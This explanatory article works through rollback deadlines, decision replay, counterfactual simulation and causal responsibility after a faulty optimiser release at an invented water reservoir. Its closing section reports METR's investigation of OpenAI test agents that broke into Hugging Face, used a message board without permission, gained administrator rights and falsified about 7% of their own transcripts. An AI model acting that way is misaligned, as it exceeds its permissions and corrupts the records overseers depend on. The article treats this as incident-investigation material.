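Working backwards from 10:00 gives the latest safe time for a rollback at the invented reservoir. This calculation leaves out the pump trip, which nobody could have predicted during the night. From 06:00 to 10:00 the town draws 1,300 m³/h and the pumps deliver at most 900 m³/h, so the reservoir loses 400 m³/h, or 1,600 m³ in total. With a surface area of 2,000 m², its level falls by 0.8 m, so it needs to be at least 2.8 m at 06:00 to end at 2.0 m.

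Let t be the time of the rollback in hours after midnight. Until then, release 15 pumps 300 m³/h less than the town draws, and the level falls by 0.15 m an hour. Afterwards, release 14's normal night flow of 500 m³/h raises it by 0.05 m an hour. The level at 06:00 is:

3.5 − 0.15t + 0.05(6 − t) = 3.8 − 0.2t

This is at least 2.8 m only if t is 5 or less, so the deadline is 05:00.

If staff instead run the pumps at full capacity after the rollback, they add 500 m³/h more than the town draws, and the level rises by 0.25 m an hour:

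3.5 − 0.15t + 0.25(6 − t) = 5.0 − 0.4t

This is at least 2.8 m if t is 5.5 or less, which moves the deadline to 05:30.

| Time of rollback | Level at that time | Level at 10:00, normal schedule | Level at 10:00, full capacity until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 3.2 m | 2.6 m | 3.4 m |
| 04:00 | 2.9 m | 2.2 m | 2.6 m |
| 05:00 | 2.75 m | 2.0 m | 2.2 m |
| 05:30 | 2.675 m | 1.9 m | 2.0 m |
| 06:00 | 2.6 m | 1.8 m | 1.8 m |

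After 05:30, no release or pump flow can keep the level at 2.0 m, so the company would have to bring in water from elsewhere or reduce demand. For a rollback at 06:00, it would need to find or save 400 m³ over the morning, about 8% of the town's normal use in those four hours.

The staff acted at 04:00, an hour before the deadline, and could expect a level of 2.2 m at 10:00. Release 14 would not pump more, because 2.2 m is within its limits. Running the pumps at full capacity until the morning peak would have used some extra electricity but given the town another 0.4 m of reserve. Someone would have had to order this, because the optimiser is designed to save energy and had no data on the night's problems.

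The deadline also depends on the demand forecast. If the town draws 10% more than expected in the morning, the reservoir needs 3.06 m at 06:00, and the deadlines move to 03:42 and 04:51. A rollback at 04:00 on the normal schedule would then have been too late. The control room should calculate the deadline from a high demand forecast and display it as soon as a new release is suspected of being faulty.

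### Automatic rollback or a human order

Software can start a rollback within seconds, at any hour. Before its November outage, Cloudflare automatically rolled back faulty software releases but not faulty configuration files. Automatic rollback depends on its trigger measurements detecting the fault, and at Microsoft the health checks passed while a bad configuration spread.

Automatic rollback can misfire. If a broken level sensor triggers the rollback, the old release will read the same sensor and fail in the same way. Software that keeps trying releases until one works might then switch back and forth between them for hours. An attacker who can imitate a fault could force a return to a release with a known security hole.

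People can recognise a broken sensor or remember that a fire crew is drawing water, but they are slower and sometimes override a safeguard that was working correctly. On 9 October 2025, three weeks before the larger failure, Microsoft engineers manually cleaned up stuck data that the protection system had blocked, and the clean-up bypassed that system. Tiwari and colleagues put the effect on availability at about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa. Microsoft now sends such clean-ups through the same checks as any other change.

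Whether an engineer or software should make the decision depends on how much time the plant has left when the alarm sounds. At the hypothetical reservoir, an alarm triggered by two hours of falling water level would sound at 02:00, three hours before the deadline for the normal schedule. That is enough time for an on-call engineer who needs an hour to respond. If the plant could reach a dangerous state in ten minutes, software has to act before the engineer responds.

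Rolling back on a suspicion usually costs little. If a needless night on release 14 costs €50 in extra electricity and a night like the one in the example costs €50,000, rolling back is worthwhile when the chance of a real fault is greater than about 0.1%. This holds only if the rollback itself is safe, which Knight's was not, so staff have to test the rollback procedure before they need it.

Software can reasonably switch control to a tested fallback by itself, while people decide which release, if any, takes over next. During the first days of a new release, while the old one still runs in shadow on the same inputs, the company could also let software return to the old release once. If the alarm continues, the software should switch to the fallback instead of a third release. It should never reinstate the withdrawn release by itself.

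### Training data from the faulty period

If the company retrains its model every day, the next training run will include data from the four hours under release 15. Much of that data is sound because the level sensor, the flow meter and all four district meters worked correctly, and readings from a night of unusually low pumping may help the model represent the plant. The optimiser's calculated town demand of 100 m³/h is false and must be removed. Engineers can replace it with the sum of the four district meter readings, which the historian still holds.

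Past decisions are more dangerous to learn from than past readings. A model trained partly to imitate earlier setpoints would learn 100 m³/h as a normal night flow and could repeat the fault even without the faulty input table. Data from the catch-up period after a rollback can skew the model in the opposite direction. Every decision record contains F, so the company can exclude release 15's decisions with one search.

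Rollback is harder if a fault goes unnoticed for three weeks under daily retraining. The model then has 21 successors, each trained partly on data from the faulty period, so returning to yesterday's weights would not help. Engineers have to use the data fingerprints in each manifest to find the last weights trained before the fault began, then retrain from there on corrected data. They have to do the same for any copy that learns in the background, or it will reintroduce the fault as the next candidate release.

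### Recording the rollback

A rollback decides what controls the plant, so it needs a record as full as any setpoint's. At the invented company, instruction 42 should be stored with:

- who ordered it, who carried it out, and at what time;
- what they had noticed, and what they believed the cause to be;
- which other targets they considered and why they rejected them;
- the level they expected at 10:00, with the forecast behind it;
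- where they saved the evidence from release 15;
- when each station confirmed its new fingerprint;
- what they did about the missing water, even if the answer is nothing.

Staff should write down what they think is causing the problem at the time, even if it later proves wrong. By the next day, someone who suspected a broken sensor at 04:00 may sincerely remember having suspected the update.

### Practising

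A rollback that nobody has tried may depend on the very system that has failed. In both of its global outages in late 2025, Cloudflare's own security controls kept staff from the tools they needed, and some internal systems were down as well. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), a pair of posts on its plan and the results, describes what the company changed. On 1 May 2026 it announced that the work was complete:

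- Most configuration changes now reach the network in stages, with monitoring and automatic rollback, as its software releases already did.
- If a machine cannot read a new file, it keeps using the last good one. If it has none, it lets traffic through without the bot check.
- Staff have backup ways of getting access to 18 key services. On 7 April 2026 more than 200 of them practised using these in a drill.

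Cloudflare judges that these changes would have prevented both outages, but the February 2026 outage came from a change made as part of the same programme. Keeping the last good file helps only when the new one is unreadable. Release 15's input table was readable, so this safeguard would have accepted it.

Microsoft tests its remedies by causing failures on purpose. In January 2026 it fed its servers a faulty configuration. Tiwari and colleagues report that a separate process that tries out each new configuration crashed as intended, and the system halted the update within about five seconds, without affecting customers. In February Microsoft simulated the complete loss of Azure Front Door and moved critical services to their backup.

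A water company can practise on a smaller scale. On a weekday afternoon with a full reservoir, staff could withdraw a sound release as if it were faulty and time how long every station takes to report the right fingerprint. Later drills could add a lost connection to the supplier's cloud, a station that doesn't respond, or a missing file from the old release. A night shift should also take part, with only its usual staff and passwords. If the drill takes 90 minutes from alarm to confirmation, staff at the hypothetical reservoir would have to start by 03:30 to meet the 05:00 deadline.

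## Finding out which decision caused the outcome

By 10:00 the staff of the invented water company have blamed a pump, a model, an input table and a slow response for the low reservoir. Investigators can test each explanation against the records. They have four jobs, best done in this order:

1. Put every event on one timeline.
2. Replay the decisions, which means running the stored release again on the stored inputs to see whether it gives the recorded outputs.
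3. Calculate what would have happened if one decision or event had been different.
4. Decide who is responsible.

People who begin with responsibility may collect evidence only about the person they already suspect.

### One timeline

The timeline combines the decision records, the control server's commands, the pump controller's log, the historian's readings, alarms, and the staff's notes and phone calls. After correcting for clock errors, investigators should mark each entry as a measurement, a report or an inference. The command of 100 m³/h at 00:05:03 comes from a log. "Nobody on the night shift noticed the falling level" is an inference, so the timeline should also explain why investigators drew it.

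Starting the timeline too late can bias the inquiry. If the first entry is the pump trip at 07:00, everything after it will look like a result of the trip. At the invented company, the timeline should go back at least to the day someone approved the new input table.

Investigators also have to add to the timeline events that should have happened but did not, such as a check of the input table or an alarm about the level. These may not appear in the logs, so investigators have to compare the timeline with the company's procedures to find them.

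### Replaying a decision

To replay the 00:05 decision, an engineer loads the release that matches the fingerprint in the record, restores any values that release had carried over from earlier decisions, such as running averages, and supplies the recorded inputs. If release 15 again proposes 100 m³/h, the stored files and inputs are enough to explain the recorded proposal.

The engineer can then change one part and run the decision again. The manifests of releases 14 and 15 differ only in the input table. If release 15 proposes 500 m³/h with the old table and all four district meter readings, the new table explains the low flow. When two releases differ in several parts, changing one part at a time can mislead, because some changes matter only in combination. Four changed parts give only 16 combinations, so the engineer can run them all.

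### Why a replay can differ from the record

A mismatch may mean that someone altered the log or archived the wrong file. It can also have harmless causes, which investigators need to rule out before they accuse anyone.

Rounding is one reason the same inputs can give different results. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds flows of 500, 0.4 and 0.4 m³/h. If it starts with 500 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 500, and adding the other 0.4 gives 500 again. If it adds the two small flows first, it gets 0.8, and 500 + 0.8 rounds to 501. Real computers usually keep more digits, but the problem remains. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, a program added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random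 orders and got 102 different totals.

Differences this small rarely affect how a pump runs, but they matter when an optimiser chooses between two plans with almost the same cost. If one plan schedules pumping before 02:00 and the other after, a rounding difference in the last digit can decide which plan is chosen, and the setpoint may change by hundreds of cubic metres an hour.

Time limits cause larger mismatches between a replay and the original run. Many solvers search on several processor cores at once and return the best plan they have found when time runs out. The cores don't always finish their work in the same order, and a busy server gets through fewer plans in 10 seconds than an idle one. A replay on an idle computer may therefore find a better plan than the original run. The log should record how many steps the search completed, so the replay can stop after the same number. Some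 solvers also have a repeatable mode, which is slower but removes the effect of timing.

An engineer needs the original seed to exactly replay a decision by a program that makes random choices. If nobody stored the seed, the engineer can only run the decision many times and see how often the recorded output appears.

Another source of mismatch is that shared servers process requests from many customers in batches, and batch size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects how the processor divides up its additions, and therefore how it rounds. One customer's answer can change because of how many other customers are using the server at that moment.

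Thinking Machines measured how much a language model's answers vary by giving a model with 235 billion weights the same request, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times. The temperature was 0, so the model should always have picked the most likely next fragment of text. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The answers were all identical for the first 102 fragments, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

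The researchers then replaced the standard arithmetic routines with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The repeatable routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions, which the researchers had not fully optimised. The repeatable routines may still give different results on another type of processor or with a different software version.

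If a hosted language model drafts the night's pumping plan, a replay that gives a different plan is weak evidence of tampering. A pump optimiser on its own server largely avoids this problem.

### Testing replay before an incident

A company can check in advance whether its records are good enough by replaying a random sample of past decisions. If it replays 59 decisions and all of them match the originals, it can be 95% confident that the mismatch rate is below 5%, because with a 5% mismatch rate the chance of 59 matches would be only 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%.

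Neighbouring decisions resemble each other, which weakens a shadow run. The resemblance does not invalidate this test, because the company draws its 59 decisions at random from the whole year.

Engineers should decide beforehand what counts as a match, for example a flow within 1 m³/h of the recorded one. They must also not replace mismatched decisions with new ones to reach 59 matches. To allow for one mismatch, they should plan from the start to replay 93 decisions.

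A mismatch rate just below 5% could mean about 5,000 faulty replays a year, possibly all from one release. Release 15 made 48 of the year's 105,120 decisions, so a random sample of 59 has less than a 3% chance of including any of them. The company should test each release separately, and it can replay every decision for a release this short-lived. Someone outside the data team should run the test from the archive on a different computer, because the original server may be gone by the time of an inquiry.

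### What would have happened otherwise

Replaying a single decision does not show how a whole night would have gone, because the stored levels result from the release that was in control. A counterfactual replay therefore needs a simulator of the plant, which works in a loop:

1. Start from the real state of the plant at midnight.
2. Give the readings to release 14 and take its proposed flow.
3. Calculate the level five minutes later from that flow and the recorded demand.
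4. Give release 14 the calculated level in place of the recorded one, and repeat until 10:00.

For the invented reservoir, the simple spreadsheet described earlier is enough. It gives these levels:

| Case | 04:00 | 06:00 | 07:00 | 10:00 (lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release 14 all night, no pump trip | 3.7 m | 3.8 m | 3.6 m | 3.0 m |
| Release 14 all night, pump trip | 3.7 m | 3.8 m | 3.6 m | 2.55 m |
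| Release 15 until 04:00, no pump trip | 2.9 m | 3.0 m | 2.8 m | 2.2 m |
| **Release 15 until 04:00, pump trip (what happened)** | **2.9 m** | **3.0 m** | **2.8 m** | **1.75 m** |
| As happened, but pumping at full capacity from 04:00 | 2.9 m | 3.4 m | 3.2 m | 2.15 m |

Neither release 15 nor the pump trip would have taken the level below 2.0 m on its own, so the duty operator and the maintenance crew are each partly right. The last row shows another cause, which nobody mentioned at 10:00. Two hours of full pumping after the rollback would have kept the level above the minimum despite the trip, so the lack of that pumping was also a cause. The timing of the rollback was a cause too, because a rollback by 02:45 would have kept the level above the minimum despite the trip, even without extra pumping.

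Before using the simulator to judge hypothetical cases, investigators should check that it reproduces what happened. They give it the recorded flows and demand and compare its levels with the measured ones. If it gives 1.80 m at 10:00 and the sensor read 1.75 m, the 0.05 m error doesn't threaten these conclusions, because the smallest margin above the limit is 0.15 m. An error of 0.20 m would threaten them. The simulator should also match other nights, including some with a full reservoir and some with the pumps at full capacity, because engineers can adjust it until it fits any single night.

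At a reservoir, investigators can avoid much of the error by starting from the measured level of 1.75 m and adding only the extra water that would have been delivered. Under release 14, the pumps would have delivered 400 m³/h more for four hours. That is 1,600 m³, or 0.8 m, which gives a level of 2.55 m. Without the trip, they would have delivered 300 m³/h more for three hours, or 0.45 m, which gives 2.2 m. An error in the recorded demand cancels out, provided the town would have drawn the same amount either way. This shortcut works because the effects add up. In a cooling plant, one setting often changes the effect of another, so investigators could use several plausible simulators and report only the conclusions that hold in all of them.

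Any simulation depends on assumptions about events outside the simulator. The table is based on the assumption that the pump would have tripped at 07:00 in any case, but the pumps had been at full capacity for exactly an hour by then. If the pump overheats after an hour at full load, it would still have tripped at 07:00 under release 14, because full pumping would still have started at 06:00. With full pumping from 04:00, however, it would have tripped at 05:00, and the level at 10:00 would have been 1.85 m. The extra pumping would then not have prevented the breach, and the criticism of the staff at 04:00 would be unfounded. Someone has to examine the motor to find out whether it overheated.

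### Causes that the but-for test misses

The table applies the but-for test, which courts also use. Under this test, an event is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. If the pump would have tripped at 07:00 anyway, then release 15, the pump trip and the normal pumping schedule after 04:00 were all causes of the breach. The company's decision years ago to build a reservoir of only 2,000 m² was probably a cause too. The test does not rank causes by importance or blame.

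The but-for test fails when two causes would each have been enough to produce the outcome. Suppose staff had not restored release 14 until 06:00, and a power failure had stopped every pump at 07:00. At 10:00, the level would have been 1.8 m with the late rollback alone, 1.65 m with the power failure alone, and 0.45 m with both. Removing just one of them would still have left the level below 2.0 m, so by this test neither caused the breach.

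Sometimes it helps to ask why the breach came when it did and why the level fell so low. If either event had not happened, the breach would have come later and the level would not have fallen as low as 0.45 m. Residents of a town that ran out of water may care more about those facts than about the moment the level crossed 2.0 m.

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to repair the test itself. The most influential attempt began with Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*. They describe the situation as a set of variables, with an equation for each that gives its value from the others. Setting a variable to a new value and recalculating the rest shows what would have happened. The version in Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, has three conditions for X = x to be a cause of an outcome φ:

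1. X = x and φ both happened.
2. There is another value x′, and a set of other variables W (possibly empty), such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ while W kept the values w that they really had. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

When W is empty, the second condition is the ordinary but-for test. Fixing some variables at their real values helps when one cause acts before another can. In Halpern's standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit it, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw is the cause.

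Something similar can happen in a pumping station if an optimiser wrongly switches off a pump whose motor is already so hot that its protection would have cut the power ten seconds later. Under the but-for test, the optimiser's command is not the cause, because the pump would have stopped anyway. The 2015 definition holds fixed the fact that the protection never operated, so the command counts as the cause. Investigators can apply that definition only if the log shows whether the protection operated.

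Under the 2015 definition, the late rollback and the power failure are together the cause, and each is "part of a cause". Under the earlier versions, each is a cause in its own right. Halpern sees an advantage in the 2015 definition because it distinguishes two events that were both needed from two that were each enough on its own.

These models don't allow loops, but the flow an optimiser sets affects the level, which affects the next flow. Investigators can handle this with separate variables for each time step, so that the level at 00:05 affects the flow at 00:05, which affects the level at 00:10.

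A more serious difficulty is that the verdict depends on the causal model. Halpern and Pearl accept that a causal claim holds only relative to the chosen variables and equations, and *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) concludes that such judgements are subjective. In one of Halpern's examples, lightning and a dropped match each suffice to burn down a forest. Adding a variable for whether the match alone started the fire makes the lightning the only cause. An expert hired by a supplier could make a similar choice when modelling pumps. Investigators should therefore publish their variables and equations and let each party propose alternatives.

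Researchers also disagree on the definition of actual causation. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) prefers the 2015 version because it is the simplest to state. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) compares twelve formal definitions and refers to dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's original account. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the right one. For most plant incidents, a table of cases like the one above is enough, and investigators need the formal definitions mainly when the but-for test identifies no cause.

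### Who is responsible

Even a complete list of causes does not settle who is responsible. English-speaking legal systems usually separate causation from responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. A court first asks whether the act was a cause in fact, normally using the but-for test. It then asks whether the act was a "proximate" cause, close enough to the harm to justify liability. Scholars disagree about whether the second question concerns facts or policy.

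Under one rule listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later human act breaks the causal link between an earlier act and the harm only if strict conditions are met. One condition is that the later actor was highly culpable, usually because they intended the harm. The staff who kept to the normal schedule at 04:00 made a mistake at most, so their choice would probably not excuse whoever approved the input table.

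Suppose a manager approved release 15 without the second signature that company rules required. The breach would not have happened without the approval, but a second signature might not have prevented it, because the second person could also have overlooked the three meters. Courts sometimes decline to impose liability in such cases, though not consistently.

Courts treat acts and failures to act differently. When two people's wrongful acts would each have been enough to cause the harm, courts hold both liable. But when two people each failed in a duty to act and either failure would have been enough, courts mostly hold neither liable. For example, if a rollback needs approval from two managers and neither answers the telephone, each failure alone is enough to keep the faulty release running. A company that requires two approvals for safety should also make one person responsible for finding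 a replacement when a manager does not answer.

None of these rules treats the optimiser as a responsible party. CISA and its partners also write that humans are ultimately responsible for a plant's physical safety.

### Feature attribution as evidence

A supplier may offer investigators an explanation instead of a replay. Feature attribution methods, such as the widely used SHAP and Integrated Gradients, score each input's contribution to an output. For release 15's proposal of 100 m³/h, such a method might give the town's demand a large negative score and almost every other input a score near zero.

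Attribution would help an engineer with 2,000 inputs find the one figure that was wrong. Researchers apply it to attacks on industrial plants for the same reason. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) explains that alarm systems based on machine learning can detect that something is wrong without identifying which sensor or actuator an attacker manipulated. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) combines attribution with a map of how a plant's components depend on each other, so that engineers can follow an attack through the process. Its example is a falsified level reading that makes a tank overflow.

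*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports mixed results for a method tested on 36 attacks against a water-treatment plant built for research. Scored on its top three candidate causes, the method got full marks on 13 attacks, partial marks on 9 and none on 14. It is accurate enough to suggest where to look first, but too unreliable to settle a dispute about the cause.

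There is also a mathematical reason for caution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are "complete", which means that their scores φ₁ to φₚ always add up to the difference between the output f(x) and the average output over some set of reference cases:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f

An optimiser that reads only the reservoir level might propose 500 m³/h at 3.5 m, the same as its average proposal over the past year. The score for the level, its only input, must then be zero. It would be zero whether the optimiser ignores the level completely or would jump to 900 m³/h at 3.4 m, so an investigator who concludes from the score that the level did not matter could be badly wrong.

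In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on feature attribution methods that are complete and "linear", which roughly means that they score inputs independently when the model simply adds up their effects. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, someone who relies only on these scores cannot, in general, do better than random guessing about how the output would respond to a changed input. The result does not apply to simple linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues find that running the model repeatedly with changed inputs can be more reliable.

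*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on the SHAP software.

Agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence that they are right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attribution scores for features inside a language model with the measured effects of changing those features. In one set-up, three methods agreed fairly well with each other but poorly with the measured effects. The scores could often identify a signal that the researchers had inserted, at 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For signals they had deleted, the results were 0.52 and 0.51. Language models are very different from pump optimisers, but the weakness would matter here because release 15's fault was that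 three meters were missing from its inputs, so no attribution method could give them a score.

Investigators need scores from the release that was running, even if the supplier refuses to hand over its model. An expert could train a substitute that makes the same predictions and explain that instead, but the explanation may not hold for the original. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that, in 93,510 comparisons across 24 data sets, explanations differed systematically between models of different types even when their predictions were the same.

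CISA and its partners encourage operators to explore explanation tools but say it is an open question whether these tools are adequate for OT. Investigators can test the inputs of an optimiser this size directly. Release 15 took about two seconds to calculate a proposal, so rerunning it with each of the 2,000 inputs replaced in turn by its value from a normal night would take just over an hour. Testing every pair on the same computer would take about 46 days, so attribution scores could help the engineer choose which pairs to try. The engineer should put the replay result, not the score, in the report as evidence.

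### Looking past single decisions

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticises the search for a decisive event. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats accidents as failures of control rather than chains of component failures. Every controller, human or automatic, acts on a model of the process it controls, and an accident becomes more likely when that model no longer matches reality. Her method covers the whole control structure, from equipment through operators and managers to suppliers and regulators. Investigators ask why the actions taken at each level seemed reasonable at the time.

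At the invented company, part of such an analysis might look like this:

| Controller | Working assumption | How it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Release 15 | The town draws 100 m³/h | The input table listed only one district meter |
| Whoever approved the release | Almost nothing has changed | The approval form gave only the model's version |
| Night shift | The optimiser is filling the reservoir | No alarm was set for a falling level |
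| Staff at 04:00 | Release 14 will restore the reserve | The screen did not forecast the level at 10:00 |

The town could lose its reserve without anything in this table breaking. The analysis also leads to different remedies than an inquiry that stops at "the data team left out three meters." Such an inquiry will probably recommend more care, but the next mistake may be in a different file.

The approach has weaknesses too. It has no natural stopping point, since a manager chose each approval form and a budget limited that choice. It can also spread responsibility so widely that nobody feels obliged to act. An investigator can add plausible factors to the list without showing that any of them mattered.

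Counterfactual replay can help with this last problem by testing the proposed remedies. In a replay that includes the pump trip, a start-up check that rejected the input table would have left release 14 in control and the level at 2.55 m. An alarm after two hours of falling level, followed by an immediate rollback, would have kept the level at 2.15 m. Both remedies would have prevented the breach, but the check would have left a much larger margin. Few simulations can test remedies such as better training, so investigators have to judge those by other means.

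### METR's inquiry into OpenAI's agents

Investigators of AI agents recently faced many of the same problems with evidence, although their case did not involve a physical plant. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed what the agents did.

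Their two main sources were a copy of the message board that the agents had used without permission, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, which could miss agents that used the board for other purposes. It later supplied a broader set of 1,196, which overlapped with the first and covered agents that had interacted with the board.

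The investigators estimated how much was missing by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A water company could do the same by picking 100 setpoint changes from its historian and looking for the decision record behind each.

The transcripts contained approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the missing times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

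The agents had experimented with falsifying their own transcripts, and about 7% contained false entries. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications but could not rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over a system that ran it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the messages but could not rule it out. Hashes lodged with an outside party during the incident would have reduced this doubt.

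The investigators also had far too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. The agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and METR could not rule out that the agents had deliberately misled it. An operator that uses AI to search its logs should choose a model unrelated to the one under investigation and have people check a random sample of the results.

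OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says that, except where noted, no information important to the report's conclusions was removed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wants such investigations to cover whether particular training runs produced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

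No well-known public inquiry seems to have reconstructed a learned optimiser's decision in a physical facility, so operators have no published case to follow and have to test their own records. For example, the invented company could give an outsider the log of an ordinary night and ask them why the flow changed at 03:00.
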